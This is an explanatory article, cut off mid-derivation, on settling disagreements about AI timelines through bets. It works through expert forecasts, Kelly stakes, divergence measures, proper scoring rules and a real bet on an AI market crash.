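# Settling disagreements about AI timelines by betting

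## What the experts disagree about and what a bet could do

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing every office job as well as a skilled professional. Experts' timelines differ by decades. Betting is an old way to handle such disagreements. Two people who give the same event different probabilities each put up money, and the outcome determines who collects. Whether betting can resolve the disagreement about AI depends on what the experts disagree about and on what "resolve" means.

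### A timeline is a spread of dates

People usually quote an AI timeline as a single year, but that year summarizes a probability distribution, which gives the probability that AI will have reached a milestone by each date. In August 2026, Brendan Halstead, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, which publishes regular forecasts of AI progress, wrote down his distribution for the "automated coder". This is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's model gave a 70% chance of reaching this milestone by January 2030 and a nearly 90% chance by January 2035. Halstead thought the model was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. His forecast therefore gives a 20% chance that the automated coder arrives between those two dates and a 20% chance that it arrives later or never.

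The year that people quote is usually their median, the date by which they think there is a 50% chance that the AI milestone will have been reached. Two forecasters can share a median and still disagree. One might put nearly all the probability between 2028 and 2032, while the other spreads it from 2027 to 2070. They would have no reason to bet on the median date, since both give it even odds, but they could bet on whether the milestone will be reached by 2040, because their probabilities for that date differ considerably.

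A median date can also mislead when forecasters give "never" a large probability. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a standing group of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others who answer forecasting questions every month. In spring 2026, its organisers asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. They defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave 80%. If it does happen, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.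 Superforecasters, people with a strong record on earlier forecasting questions, also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The 2050 estimate assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the probabilities by the 80% chance that it does gives about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. This is rough because each figure is a median across many people. The date at which the typical panelist should accept an even bet is therefore after 2050.

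### How far apart the forecasts are

Part of the spread in forecasts comes from the choice of milestone. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, gives the medians from the latest large survey of AI researchers as 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for "full automation of labor". In a survey one year earlier, the medians were 2060 and 2164. The 69-year gap between the two milestones in the latest survey is about five times the 13 years by which the nearer median moved between surveys.

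The researchers still differ widely when the milestone is held fixed. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reanalyses the 2023 round of that survey. It pools the questions about tasks and occupations and shows the range of individual answers, which earlier summaries had left out. The median researcher gave a 20% chance that full automation would be feasible by 2048, but a quarter of them gave less than 1% and another quarter gave more than 60%. The median alone can therefore hide wide disagreement, though these answers are three years old and are weak evidence of what the same people believe now.

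Only part of this width is disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the paper that introduced LEAP and its 339 experts, attributes about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and about half to differences between experts. Only the differences between experts can support a bet. Two people who both spread their probability evenly over the same fifty years are very unsure, but they agree, so neither has a reason to bet against the other.

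The most recent forecasts by named individuals are much earlier than the surveys, and they moved quickly in November 2026 after a report by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused most of the acceleration. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. They also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the member of the group with the shortest timeline, had given the superhuman researcher only an even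 chance of arriving before 2029. His median for the automated coder had already moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 over the first quarter of the year (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

Others read the same evidence and stopped short of that. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center, told Dwarkesh Patel there was a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government would exist within a year (*Paul Christiano*, 2026). Early in 2026, Patel himself would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November he expected it by 2030, a change he explains in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026).

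The gaps between these forecasts and the LEAP panel's are large. The typical LEAP expert gives AGI about a 20% chance by 2039, while Lifland and colleagues give at least a 35% chance before 2028 to something that sounds harder, an AI better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks. Differences in definition can explain a little of this, because LEAP also requires a product on sale and a limit on its cost. Timing explains some more, since the panel answered in April and May, half a year before the METR report. Lifland and colleagues, like Christiano, also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development down. An ordinary bet on a calendar date doesn't include that condition unless the parties write it in, so someone who expects governments to step in could accept every technical claim Lifland and colleagues make and still bet against their dates.

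### Stake, odds and implied probability

At the end of that month, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brought together two people whose disagreement was easier to bet on, Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher whose median forecast for full automation is 2040. Patel identified their main disagreement as the probability of an intelligence explosion that produces AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put it at around 20% and Kokotajlo above 50%.

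Suppose Kokotajlo bets $10 that this will happen and Erdil bets $20 that it will not. Each sum is that person's stake, the amount he loses if the other side wins. The odds are 2:1 against the event, because someone who backs it can win two dollars for every dollar risked. The implied probability is the probability at which neither side would expect to gain on average. It equals the backer's stake divided by the total of both stakes, here 10/30, or about 33%. Anyone who thinks the event is more likely than that should prefer Kokotajlo's side, and anyone who thinks it is less likely should prefer Erdil's. Kokotajlo's own probability is above 33% and Erdil's is below it, so both would consider the bet a good one.

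Even this pair of forecasts would need to cover the same period before anyone could bet on them. In the conversation, Erdil gave 10% to 20% for the three years to November 2029, but Patel's summary stops at the start of 2029. According to Patel, the two forecasters also agreed that their probabilities do not differ hugely and that civilisation needs a serious plan on either number. A disagreement can be large enough to bet on and still make little difference to what the bettors think should be done.

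### Soklakov's proposal

The fullest case for treating such gaps as bets comes from finance. Statisticians measure how far apart two probability distributions are with formulas called divergences. In *Economics of Disagreement*, written while he worked at Deutsche Bank, Soklakov (2018) complains that the resulting numbers mean little to most people and don't help end the argument. He proposes turning the disagreement into an investment and using the return to measure the disagreement's size.

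Soklakov imagines two scientists, Maggie and Bob, who expect different results from an experiment. Maggie, who is rich, offers to sell any contract that pays out according to the result. She sets each price at the average payout under her own probabilities, so she considers every sale fair. Bob's probabilities are different, so he thinks some of her contracts are too cheap. He chooses the combination that suits his beliefs and tolerance for risk. The rate at which he then expects his money to grow is Soklakov's measure of the disagreement. Bob can compare it with the interest on a savings account to see whether he and Maggie differ a little or a lot. The measure builds on a 1956 result by John Kelly, which related a gambler's expected growth to the distance between the gambler's beliefs and the odds.

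Over many rounds, Bob gains money at Maggie's expense if his probabilities are correct and loses money if hers are. Soklakov describes the result as a social mechanism in which "funds flow naturally to support a more accurate view". Nobody has to take Maggie's role, because several people with different beliefs and budgets can trade among themselves, and a market price will form between their views.

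For AI timelines, the result of the experiment is the date on which AI reaches the milestone. An expert with a median of 2050 would sell contracts on 2027 or 2028 very cheaply, and Kokotajlo would find them a bargain. Soklakov also concludes that if the two sides decline to trade, either the gap between them is too small for the bet to compete with other investments, or it is not genuine, meaning that it fails to capture what divides them. Some arguments about timelines do look like the second case, with one person talking about coding and the other about the whole economy. But the conclusion follows only if both sides could expect to collect their winnings, which may not be true of a bet about the distant future of AI.

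The proposal's worst fit with AI timelines is that it relies on repeated bets. Bob can count on his expected growth only "in the long run", by reinvesting the proceeds of each round in the next, and Soklakov's figures include a run of a hundred rounds. Soklakov suggests a real use in a game between climate scientists and climate sceptics, and he asks for forecasts "preferably with short time horizons" so that the bets can be repeated. AI will reach a given milestone only once, so a bet on AGI by 2050 gives one result after more than twenty years.

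Bettors could try to get around this by splitting a long timeline into near-term questions, but the LEAP answers suggest that groups who disagree about the long term may agree about the near term. The organisers asked about METR's time horizon, which is the length of the longest software task, in hours of human expert work, that an AI completes with 80% success. For the end of 2026, the median forecasts of experts, superforecasters and the general public were 3.4, 3.5 and 3 hours. For the year in which the horizon reaches eight hours, the medians were 2030, 2028 and 2037. Judging by their medians, superforecasters and the public had almost nothing to bet about on the first question, though they differed by nine years on the second.

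Near-term questions can still reveal sharp disagreements. In August 2026, the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's model-based forecasts gave a less than 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more by November. Lifland and colleagues now read the METR report as implying a speed-up of exactly 1.7. Anyone who found that plausible in August could have bet on it at odds better than 24:1 and had an answer within three months. That answer would have been an estimate, though, and METR's own range for the total acceleration at Anthropic was 1.3 to 3.

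### What "resolve" can mean

Soklakov recommends betting as a way of "closing real disagreements", a phrase that covers several outcomes. The most modest is settling the bet, which means someone decides whether the milestone arrived in time and the loser pays. Kokotajlo and Erdil could do that on the first day of 2029.

Moving money to the better forecaster is a more demanding goal, and a single bet cannot guarantee it. If the right probability is exactly 20%, the person who says 20% and bets accordingly will still lose one time in five. Soklakov's claim about the flow of funds is about this goal, but it requires many rounds of betting, which timelines do not supply. Forecasters can also be compared without bets. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated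 it most and AI experts less, while company leaders had been a little too optimistic. That record counts in favour of people with shorter timelines, though 18 months of results cannot test a forecast for 2050.

The third possible meaning is that the two people now give the milestone nearly the same probability. This kind of agreement can come without a bet. LEAP asked the same panelists twice, nine months apart, to rate AI's expected impact by 2040 on a scale where credit cards rank at 7 and electricity at 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which cut the gap between the groups by about half with no money at stake. A bet can also fail to produce agreement, because the loser may pay in full but call the result bad luck and move the predicted date back by five years.

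Three features of the AI case could keep a bet from achieving some or all of this. People differ in risk aversion, so the size of a stake may reflect willingness to take risks as much as belief. They also differ in wealth, so a rich person's opinion may count for more than a better-informed one. And some milestones may have no date that both sides would accept, so a bet on them could not be settled.

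## Working out the odds, the stakes and the expected gains

Suppose Ana thinks AI has a 50% chance of reaching some milestone by the end of 2030, while Ben thinks it has a 10% chance. Real experts differ by as much. Ana and Ben each have $10,000, and they need a price and two stakes to bet.

The simplest way to set up the bet is with a contract that pays $1 if AI reaches the milestone in time and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 30 cents implies a probability of 30%. The buyer risks 30 cents to win 70, and the seller risks 70 cents to win 30. This price is halfway between Ana's probability of 50% and Ben's of 10%, so Ana expects to make 20 cents on each contract she buys, and Ben expects to make 20 cents on each one he sells. They still have to decide how many contracts to trade.

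### The Kelly stake

If Ana cared only about her average wealth, she would spend all $10,000 on contracts, since each one adds 20 cents to the average. By her own estimate, she would then have an even chance of losing everything. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, considered a gambler who faces a long series of favourable bets and reinvests the proceeds. A gambler who stakes everything each time will eventually go broke. One who maximises the expected logarithm of wealth at every bet will, in the long run, get ahead of gamblers who bet differently and stay ahead. This works because repeated bets multiply wealth, and logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum, whose average becomes predictable over many bets.

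The best stake follows from a short calculation. Let p be Ana's probability, m the price and f the fraction of her wealth that she stakes. If AI reaches the milestone, each dollar she started with becomes 1 − f + f/m. If it doesn't, each dollar becomes 1 − f. The expected logarithm of her wealth, per dollar, is therefore

p ln(1 − f + f/m) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

At the maximum, a small change in f makes no difference to this quantity, which means that

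p(1 − m) / (m + f(1 − m)) = (1 − p) / (1 − f).

Solving for f gives the Kelly stake:

f = (p − m) / (1 − m).

Ana's stake is 0.20/0.70, or 29% of her wealth, which is $2,857. Ben is betting on the opposite outcome, so he replaces each probability with its complement. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) gives the resulting stake as (m − p)/m. For Ben this is 0.20/0.30, or 67% of his wealth, which is $6,667.

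A price of 30 cents requires Ana to put up 30% of the total and Ben 70%, and their stakes meet this requirement. The stakes match at the midpoint between their views because Ana and Ben are equally rich. If one were richer, the price would move toward that person's view. Hardly anyone would stake two-thirds of their wealth on one question, and gamblers who use Kelly's formula often stake only a fixed share of the amount it gives.

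Ben should stake more than twice as much as Ana, even though both are 20 percentage points away from the price. In *The Kelly Criterion*, Lynn explains that the formula sets the fraction of wealth to stake at the expected profit per dollar staked, divided by the odds. His examples are a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, in a bet at even money, and a loaded die that shows a six 20% of the time, in a bet that pays 5 to 1. Both offer an expected profit of 20 cents per dollar, but the Kelly stake is 20% of wealth on the coin and only 4% on the die, because the die usually loses. Ana's bet is like the one on the die. She expects a larger profit per dollar than Ben does, but she also thinks she has a 50% chance of losing.

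Kelly noticed that his gambler can ignore the posted odds, so the same bet can be run another way. Ana divides her whole $10,000 according to her probabilities, putting $5,000 on "yes" and $5,000 on "no", and Ben puts $1,000 on "yes" and $9,000 on "no". Once the outcome is known, they share the $20,000 pool in proportion to what each put on the correct answer. If the answer is yes, Ana gets five-sixths of the pool, or $16,667. She would have the same amount after buying $2,857 of "yes" contracts at 30 cents.

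### Why both expect to gain

With the Kelly stake, Ana's wealth is multiplied by p/m if AI reaches the milestone and by (1 − p)/(1 − m) if it does not. The same expressions work for Ben with his own p. They end up with these amounts:

| Outcome | Ana's wealth | Ben's wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone by the end of 2030 | $16,667 | $3,333 |
| No milestone by then | $7,143 | $12,857 |

Each person's expected log-growth is the average of the logarithms of the two multipliers, weighted by that person's probabilities:

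D(p||m) = p ln(p/m) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − m)).

This quantity is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, of the person's beliefs from the price. It is zero when the two probabilities are equal and rises as they move apart. It is 0.087 for Ana and 0.116 for Ben. To someone who values wealth by its logarithm, these bets are as good as guaranteed gains of 9.1% and 12.3%.

The bet only moves money between Ana and Ben, so they cannot both gain. They can both expect to gain because they assign different probabilities to the outcome. Ana thinks she is equally likely to win $6,667 or lose $2,857, for an average profit of $1,905. Ben thinks he has a 90% chance of winning $2,857 and a 10% chance of losing $6,667, so his average profit is also $1,905. Under any single set of probabilities, one person's average gain is the other's average loss, so Ben expects Ana to lose $1,905 on average.

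The average of their expected log-growth rates, weighted by each person's share of the total wealth, measures how much they disagree. Here it is (0.087 + 0.116)/2, or 0.102. This is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their beliefs, defined as the average relative entropy of each belief from the weighted average of both. For two equally wealthy people, its maximum is ln 2, or 0.693, which occurs when one is certain of "yes" and the other is certain of "no", since each then expects to double their money.

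The Jensen–Shannon divergence also measures how much a neutral observer should expect to learn from the bet's outcome. Suppose the observer thinks Ana and Ben are equally likely to have the right probability. Finding out which of them has it would provide one bit of information, or 0.693 nats. The outcome of the bet provides 0.102 nats on average, about 15% as much. So even when the two probabilities are as far apart as 50% and 10%, one bet on average leaves most of the observer's uncertainty unresolved.

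If AI reaches the milestone, Ana ends up with five times as much money as Ben. The observer should also now consider her probability five times as likely as his to be the right one, because she gave the event five times the probability that he did. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that Kelly bettors always redistribute wealth according to Bayes' rule for updating beliefs on evidence.

Kelly's reason for using the logarithm applies only to repeated bets. He gives the example of a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. This gambler should put the whole dollar each week on the bet with the highest expected profit. For a single bet, log-growth is the right target only if Ana and Ben value money logarithmically.

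### How the true probability changes the result

Relative entropy gives the growth that each person expects if their own belief is correct. If the true probability is t, a Kelly bettor's average log-growth is instead

D(t||m) − D(t||p).

Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026) state in *KellyBench* that a bettor's wealth therefore grows only if their probabilities are closer to the truth than the price is. Soklakov derives the same expression for realised returns. If the true probability is 50%, Ana's average log-growth is the 0.087 she expected and Ben's is −0.424. If it is 10%, Ben's is the 0.116 he expected and Ana's is −0.252.

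Ana's average log-growth is positive only if the true probability is above 39.7%, and Ben's is positive only if it is below 18.6%, so both do badly if it falls between those figures. If the true probability is 30%, the price is exactly right and both average zero profit in dollars, but their average log-growth is −0.082 for Ana and −0.154 for Ben. Two people with extreme and opposite views can therefore both harm themselves by betting the full Kelly amount against each other.

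In *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions*, Aldous and Bruss (2023) analyse a "gentleman's bet", in which two friends trade at the midpoint of their probabilities, with the number of contracts proportional to the gap between them. On average, whoever is closer to the truth makes a profit in dollars. If both people's errors average out to zero over many bets, each person's average profit is proportional to the difference between their mean squared errors. For instance, at a true probability of 35%, Ana would make $476 on average from her 9,524 contracts, even though her average log-growth would be negative.

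*KellyBench* illustrates how hard it can be to beat a good price. Grady and colleagues had AI models bet through a simulation of the 2023–24 English Premier League football season, using the bookmakers' real odds. Every model lost money on average over five attempts, and the best lost 8%. The bookmakers' margin of about 5.3% explains part of these losses, and newer models may do better than those of April 2026. Ana and Ben pay no margin, but they have no experienced bookmaker setting their price, so the midpoint of their two opinions about 2030 could be far from the truth.

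### Betting on the whole timeline

A single date uses only part of what Ana and Ben believe. Suppose they divide the future into four ranges and trade a separate contract on each. The price of each contract is again the average of their probabilities:

| When AI reaches the milestone | Ana | Ben | Price | Ana's final wealth | Ben's final wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2028 | 35% | 5% | $0.200 | $17,500 | $2,500 |
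| 2029–2032 | 30% | 15% | $0.225 | $13,333 | $6,667 |
| 2033–2040 | 20% | 30% | $0.250 | $8,000 | $12,000 |
| After 2040 or never | 15% | 50% | $0.325 | $4,615 | $15,385 |

The pool works as before. Ana puts $3,500 on the first range, $3,000 on the second and so on, and Ben splits his money according to his own probabilities. They then share the $20,000 in proportion to what each put on the correct range. Expected log-growth is still the relative entropy, now with one term for each range. Ana expects log-growth of 0.122 and Ben expects 0.140.

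If they bet only on whether AI will reach the milestone by the end of 2032, Ana's probability is 65%, Ben's is 20% and the price is 42.5 cents. Expected log-growth falls to 0.102 for Ana and 0.113 for Ben, which is the most either can get from the three possible cut-offs. A cut-off at the end of 2028 would give them 0.061 and 0.094, and one at the end of 2040 would give them 0.080 and 0.065.

Merging ranges loses value because it hides disagreements within each group. Ana thinks the contract for 2028 is a better bargain than the one for 2029–2032, since her probability is 1.75 times the price of the first and 1.33 times the price of the second. With a single cut-off, she has to buy both in a fixed proportion. This is a case of the data processing inequality. As *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) explains, grouping outcomes can never increase the relative entropy between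 two distributions.

In this example, a single well-chosen cut-off date keeps 84% of Ana's expected log-growth and 81% of Ben's. It also lets them settle the bet by the end of 2032, whereas the four-range version could tie up their money until the end of 2040.

### Paying the difference in scores

So far Ana and Ben have reported their probabilities honestly, but the midpoint price gives them a reason not to. If Ana learns that Ben's probability is 10%, she can claim that hers is 20% and buy the same contract for 15 cents instead of 30. Aldous and Bruss acknowledge this problem in a footnote, noting that they use the word "gentleman" for that reason.

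The Kelly pool has the same weakness. If Ben honestly divides his money 10% to 90%, Ana does best by acting as if her own probability were about 30%, which raises her expected log-growth from 0.087 to 0.136. *The Parimutuel Kelly Probability Scoring Rule* (Johnstone, 2007) studies Kelly bets within a closed group of forecasters and finds that honest reporting is not the best strategy. It also finds that near-honesty can be an equilibrium under realistic conditions, meaning that nobody gains by departing from it while the others keep to it. With only two bettors, though, each report has a large effect on the price, which the Kelly derivation ignores because it assumes that each person takes the price as given.

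Ana and Ben can avoid the problem with a scoring rule, a formula that grades a stated probability once the outcome is known. The rule is proper if people get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability a person gave to what happened. Ana and Ben can agree that whoever scores lower will pay the other $1,000 for each unit of difference.

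If AI reaches the milestone, Ana scores ln 0.5 and Ben scores ln 0.1. The difference is ln 5, or 1.609, so Ben pays $1,609. If it does not, Ana still scores ln 0.5 but Ben scores ln 0.9. The difference is ln 1.8, or 0.588, so Ana pays $588. Ana expects to make $511 and Ben expects to make $368. These are again relative entropies, multiplied by $1,000, but they measure how far each person's beliefs are from the other's instead of from a price.

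Ana does best by reporting her true belief, 50%, because her payment is her own score minus Ben's, and her report can't change Ben's score. If she claimed 20%, Ben would pay her only $693 on "yes" and she would pay him $118 on "no". Given her true belief, her expected profit would fall from $511 to $288.

The quadratic score works similarly. The blog post *Even Odds* derives the rule for two bettors from the requirements that neither should gain by lying and both should expect the same profit. One reader summarizes the rule as each person paying the other the square of their surprise, where surprise is the probability they gave to what did not happen. If the outcome is "yes", Ana's surprise is 0.5 and Ben's is 0.9, so Ben owes 0.81 minus 0.25, or 0.56 of an agreed maximum. If it is "no", Ana owes 0.25 minus 0.01, or 0.24 of the maximum.

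The following table is scaled so that Ben risks $1,609 under every rule when both are honest. The last column gives Ana's expected profit if she falsely claims 20%. Under fixed odds, Ben's stake stays at $1,609 whatever she claims.

| Rule | Ben pays on "yes" | Ana pays on "no" | Ana expects | Ben expects | Ana expects if she claims 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed odds at the midpoint | $1,609 | $690 | $460 | $460 | $663 |
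| Quadratic score | $1,609 | $690 | $460 | $460 | $201 |
| Logarithmic score | $1,609 | $588 | $511 | $368 | $288 |

When both people are honest, the quadratic score gives the same bet as fixed odds at the midpoint. Unlike fixed odds, the quadratic score reduces the stakes as the two reports get closer. Ana still gets a better price by claiming 20%, but she can buy so little at that price that the lie costs her money.

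This protection disappears if the bettors change the stakes afterwards. *Cheating at Bets with the Even Odds Algorithm* describes a bettor who thinks the chance of rain is 80%, claims 65% against an opponent's 60%, and then proposes multiplying the tiny resulting bet by ten. His expected profit is $0.40 if he is honest, $0.18 if he lies, and about $1.80 if he lies and the opponent agrees to the larger bet. Ana could do the same to Ben by claiming 20% and then suggesting that they restore his stake to $1,609, which would bring her expected profit back to $663. Bettors can prevent this by agreeing on the maximum stake before anyone reveals a probability and then keeping to the calculated amounts.

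People may find the amounts the rule calculates hard to accept, because they are often small. One reader who tried the rule in two betting groups reported that two prominent members of one group refused to use it again after their bet came out much smaller than they had expected. Another reader pointed out that the bettors still have most of their money and can make a second bet with it. If they expect to make a second bet, they have a reason to misreport in the first one.

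The logarithmic and quadratic scores differ most for people who are nearly certain. Suppose Ben says 0.1% when he could have said 1%. If AI then reaches the milestone, the lower probability costs him an extra $2,303 under the logarithmic score at $1,000 per unit, but only about $18 under the quadratic score with a maximum of $1,000. The logarithmic score therefore gives people a much stronger reason to distinguish between probabilities such as 1% and 0.1%. That matters for AI timelines, where many researchers give probabilities below 1%.

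The drawback is that losses under the logarithmic score have no limit. Someone who says 0% and is wrong owes an infinite amount. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) proves a related result about two people who put up equal stakes and cannot lose more than those stakes. If the payout rule rewards honesty, treats both people alike and pays out exactly what they put in, it must come from a bounded proper scoring rule. The smooth rules the paper considers include the quadratic score but exclude the unrestricted logarithmic score. Ana and Ben could still use the logarithmic score if they allowed only probabilities between 1% and 99%. Neither could then owe more than $4,595, but anyone whose real belief lay outside those limits would have to misstate it.

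The scores also treat whole timelines differently. With the logarithmic score, moving from the single 2032 cut-off to the four date ranges raises Ana's expected profit from $477 to $627 and Ben's from $426 to $522. With the usual quadratic score for several outcomes, which adds the squared errors across all of them, the same change would lower each person's expected profit from $405 to $245 at $1,000 per unit. *From First Principles to Multi-scale Decomposition* (2025) gives the theorem behind this contrast. Every proper score has its own measure of how far apart two beliefs are, and the logarithmic score's is relative entropy. With three or more outcomes, relative entropy is the only such measure, apart from rescaling, that processing or merging the outcomes can never increase. For a bet on a detailed timeline, the logarithmic score is the better choice if the bettors can afford its losses.

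Larger groups can use the same idea. Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, compare each person's payment with the average payment to everyone else, which keeps honest forecasting optimal and rewards the better forecasters. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) reviews a version for people who want to risk different amounts. This version multiplies each person's wager by the difference between their score and the wager-weighted average score. Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2014) show that the quadratic form of this rule is essentially the only one that meets a short list of requirements, including that nobody can gain by splitting a wager among false identities.

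All these guarantees assume that people want to maximise their expected winnings. Experts who bet in public may care more about beating a rival. *Probability elicitation, scoring rules, and competition among forecasters* shows that experts with this goal will typically report probabilities closer to 0% or 100% than they believe, even under a proper scoring rule.

The same paper shows how someone who knows about this motive can adjust the reported probabilities for it. Lambert and colleagues also assume that people do not change their beliefs in response to what others do, but they find that their rule still performs well when people learn from one another.

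### The AI market crash bet

In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Abramovitch (2025) announced on 8 May 2025 that Remmelt would pay $5,000 if the AI market did not crash by the end of 2026, and Abramovitch would pay $25,000 if it did. They defined a crash as at least two of the following: OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 falling below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's revenue for either year falling below $400 million, and Nvidia's data centre revenue falling below $8.5 billion in any quarter. Remmelt put his chance of winning at roughly 25%, and Abramovitch put it at about 4%.

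The implied probability was 5/30, or 16.7%, which is above the 14.5% midpoint of their beliefs. The agreed terms were therefore somewhat better for Abramovitch. If his $25,000 stake stays the same, the rules compare as follows:

| Terms | Remmelt's stake | Implied probability | Remmelt expects | Abramovitch expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As agreed | $5,000 | 16.7% | $2,500 | $3,800 |
| Midpoint odds or quadratic score | $4,240 | 14.5% | $3,070 | $3,070 |
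| Logarithmic score | $3,368 | 11.9% | $3,724 | $2,233 |

Under Kelly's formula, Remmelt would stake 10% of his wealth at the agreed odds and Abramovitch would stake 76%. Their actual stakes would match the formula if Remmelt had $50,000 and Abramovitch had about $33,000. Their beliefs alone cannot explain the size of the bet, and their comments suggest that they were not choosing stakes this way. Remmelt said he did not have a high income, while Abramovitch said he had offered to bet more.

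Remmelt also had a reason to accept worse odds than his beliefs justified. He regarded the bet as a hedge and planned to give any winnings to someone who would organise communities to resist weakened AI companies after a crash. A dollar would be worth more to him after a crash than in a continuing boom. The odds someone accepts on a hedge can therefore imply a higher probability than they actually assign to the event.

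Eleven days after announcing the bet, and long before it could be settled, Remmelt lowered his estimate from 25% to 12.5%, more than halfway to Abramovitch's 4%. He explained that it was hard to imagine so many paying customers leaving and that revenues had been growing. At 12.5%, he expected to lose $1,250 on average. He acknowledged that Abramovitch now had the better side of the bet, but he kept to the agreement.

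In the comments on *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, a reader calculated in early 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both already passed their revenue thresholds for 2025 and 2026. Two of the three conditions could no longer be met, so there could be no crash as the bet defined it. Abramovitch agreed and said he had asked Remmelt for payment.

The outcome was much weaker evidence than the payment might suggest. Abramovitch had given "no crash" a 96% chance and Remmelt had originally given it 75%, so the outcome was 1.28 times as likely under Abramovitch's forecast. An observer who had found the two forecasts equally credible should have raised their confidence in Abramovitch's only from 50% to 56%.

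## Betting between people of unequal wealth

Ana and Ben's price of 30 cents was halfway between their beliefs only because each had $10,000. If Ben had $190,000 instead, and their probabilities stayed at 50% and 10%, the price at which their Kelly stakes match would fall to 12 cents.

### Wealth as a weight on opinion

The new price follows from a theorem that Beygelzimer and colleagues prove for any number of Kelly bettors. The Kelly stake on "yes" is (p − m)/(1 − m) of a bettor's wealth W, and each contract costs m. Someone whose probability p is above the price therefore buys

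W(p − m) / (m(1 − m))

contracts. By the same reasoning, someone whose probability is below the price sells W(m − p)/(m(1 − m)) contracts, which is the same expression with the opposite sign. At the market price purchases equal sales, so the expression adds up to zero across all bettors. The denominator is the same for everyone and drops out, leaving

m = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ,

where each w is a bettor's share of the total wealth. The price is therefore the wealth-weighted average of the bettors' probabilities. Ana has 5% of the money and Ben has 95%, so the price is 0.05 × 50% + 0.95 × 10%, or 12%.

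| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Starting wealth | $10,000 | $190,000 |
| Kelly stake | $4,318 | $31,667 |
| Wealth if AI reaches the milestone | $41,667 | $158,333 |
| Wealth if it does not | $5,682 | $194,318 |
| Expected profit | $13,674 | $720 |
| Expected log-growth | 0.431 | 0.002 |

Ana expects about five times the log-growth she expected when they were equally rich, because the price is now much further from her belief. Ben's expected log-growth has fallen almost to zero. To him the bet is worth the same as a guaranteed gain of 0.2%, or about $380, and he has to risk $31,667 until the end of 2030 to get it. He could earn as much from one year's interest on that stake at 1.2%. Ben might well decline this bet even though he and Ana are still 40 percentage points apart, which would contradict Soklakov's conclusion that people who decline to trade either hardly disagree or have misdescribed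 their disagreement.

The theorem assumes that everyone takes the price as given. That would be reasonable if the $190,000 belonged to hundreds of small sceptics competing to sell to Ana. A single rich sceptic can make more by offering fewer contracts. If Ben knows that Ana will stake the Kelly amount at any price, he should hold out for about 25 cents, which raises his expected profit from $720 to $2,000. So the price in a bet between two people depends on how they bargain as well as how much money they have.

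### How each result changes the weights

A "yes" multiplies each Kelly bettor's wealth by p/m. Since m is the weighted average of everyone's probabilities, bettor i's new share of the wealth is

wᵢpᵢ / (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ).

This is Bayes' rule, with the starting shares of wealth in place of an observer's initial beliefs about who has the right forecast. After a "no", the same formula applies with 1 − p in place of p. But the starting shares need not be sensible beliefs, since Ben may have made his money in property rather than by forecasting well.

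If AI reaches the milestone, Ana's share of the wealth rises from 5% to 21%. Suppose the two then bet on another milestone, independent of the first, and each gives it the same probability as before. The price starts at 18 cents. A second "yes" would raise Ana's share to 57%, and a third, on another such milestone, would raise it to 87%. Each "yes" multiplies the ratio of Ana's wealth to Ben's by five, and each "no" multiplies it by five-ninths.

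AI milestones are unlikely to be independent, since fast progress that brings one would tend to bring the others. After the first "yes", Ben would probably raise his probability for the next milestone. If he went up to 30% and Ana to 60%, a second "yes" would raise her share only to 34%. The smaller change is appropriate because the second result would then be weaker evidence about whose forecasts are better.

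Beygelzimer and colleagues also put a limit on how far the price can lag behind the best bettor. They grade forecasts by log loss, which is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed, added up over all the bets. Multiplying together the changes in a bettor's wealth share gives

final share = w × e^(L − Lᵢ),

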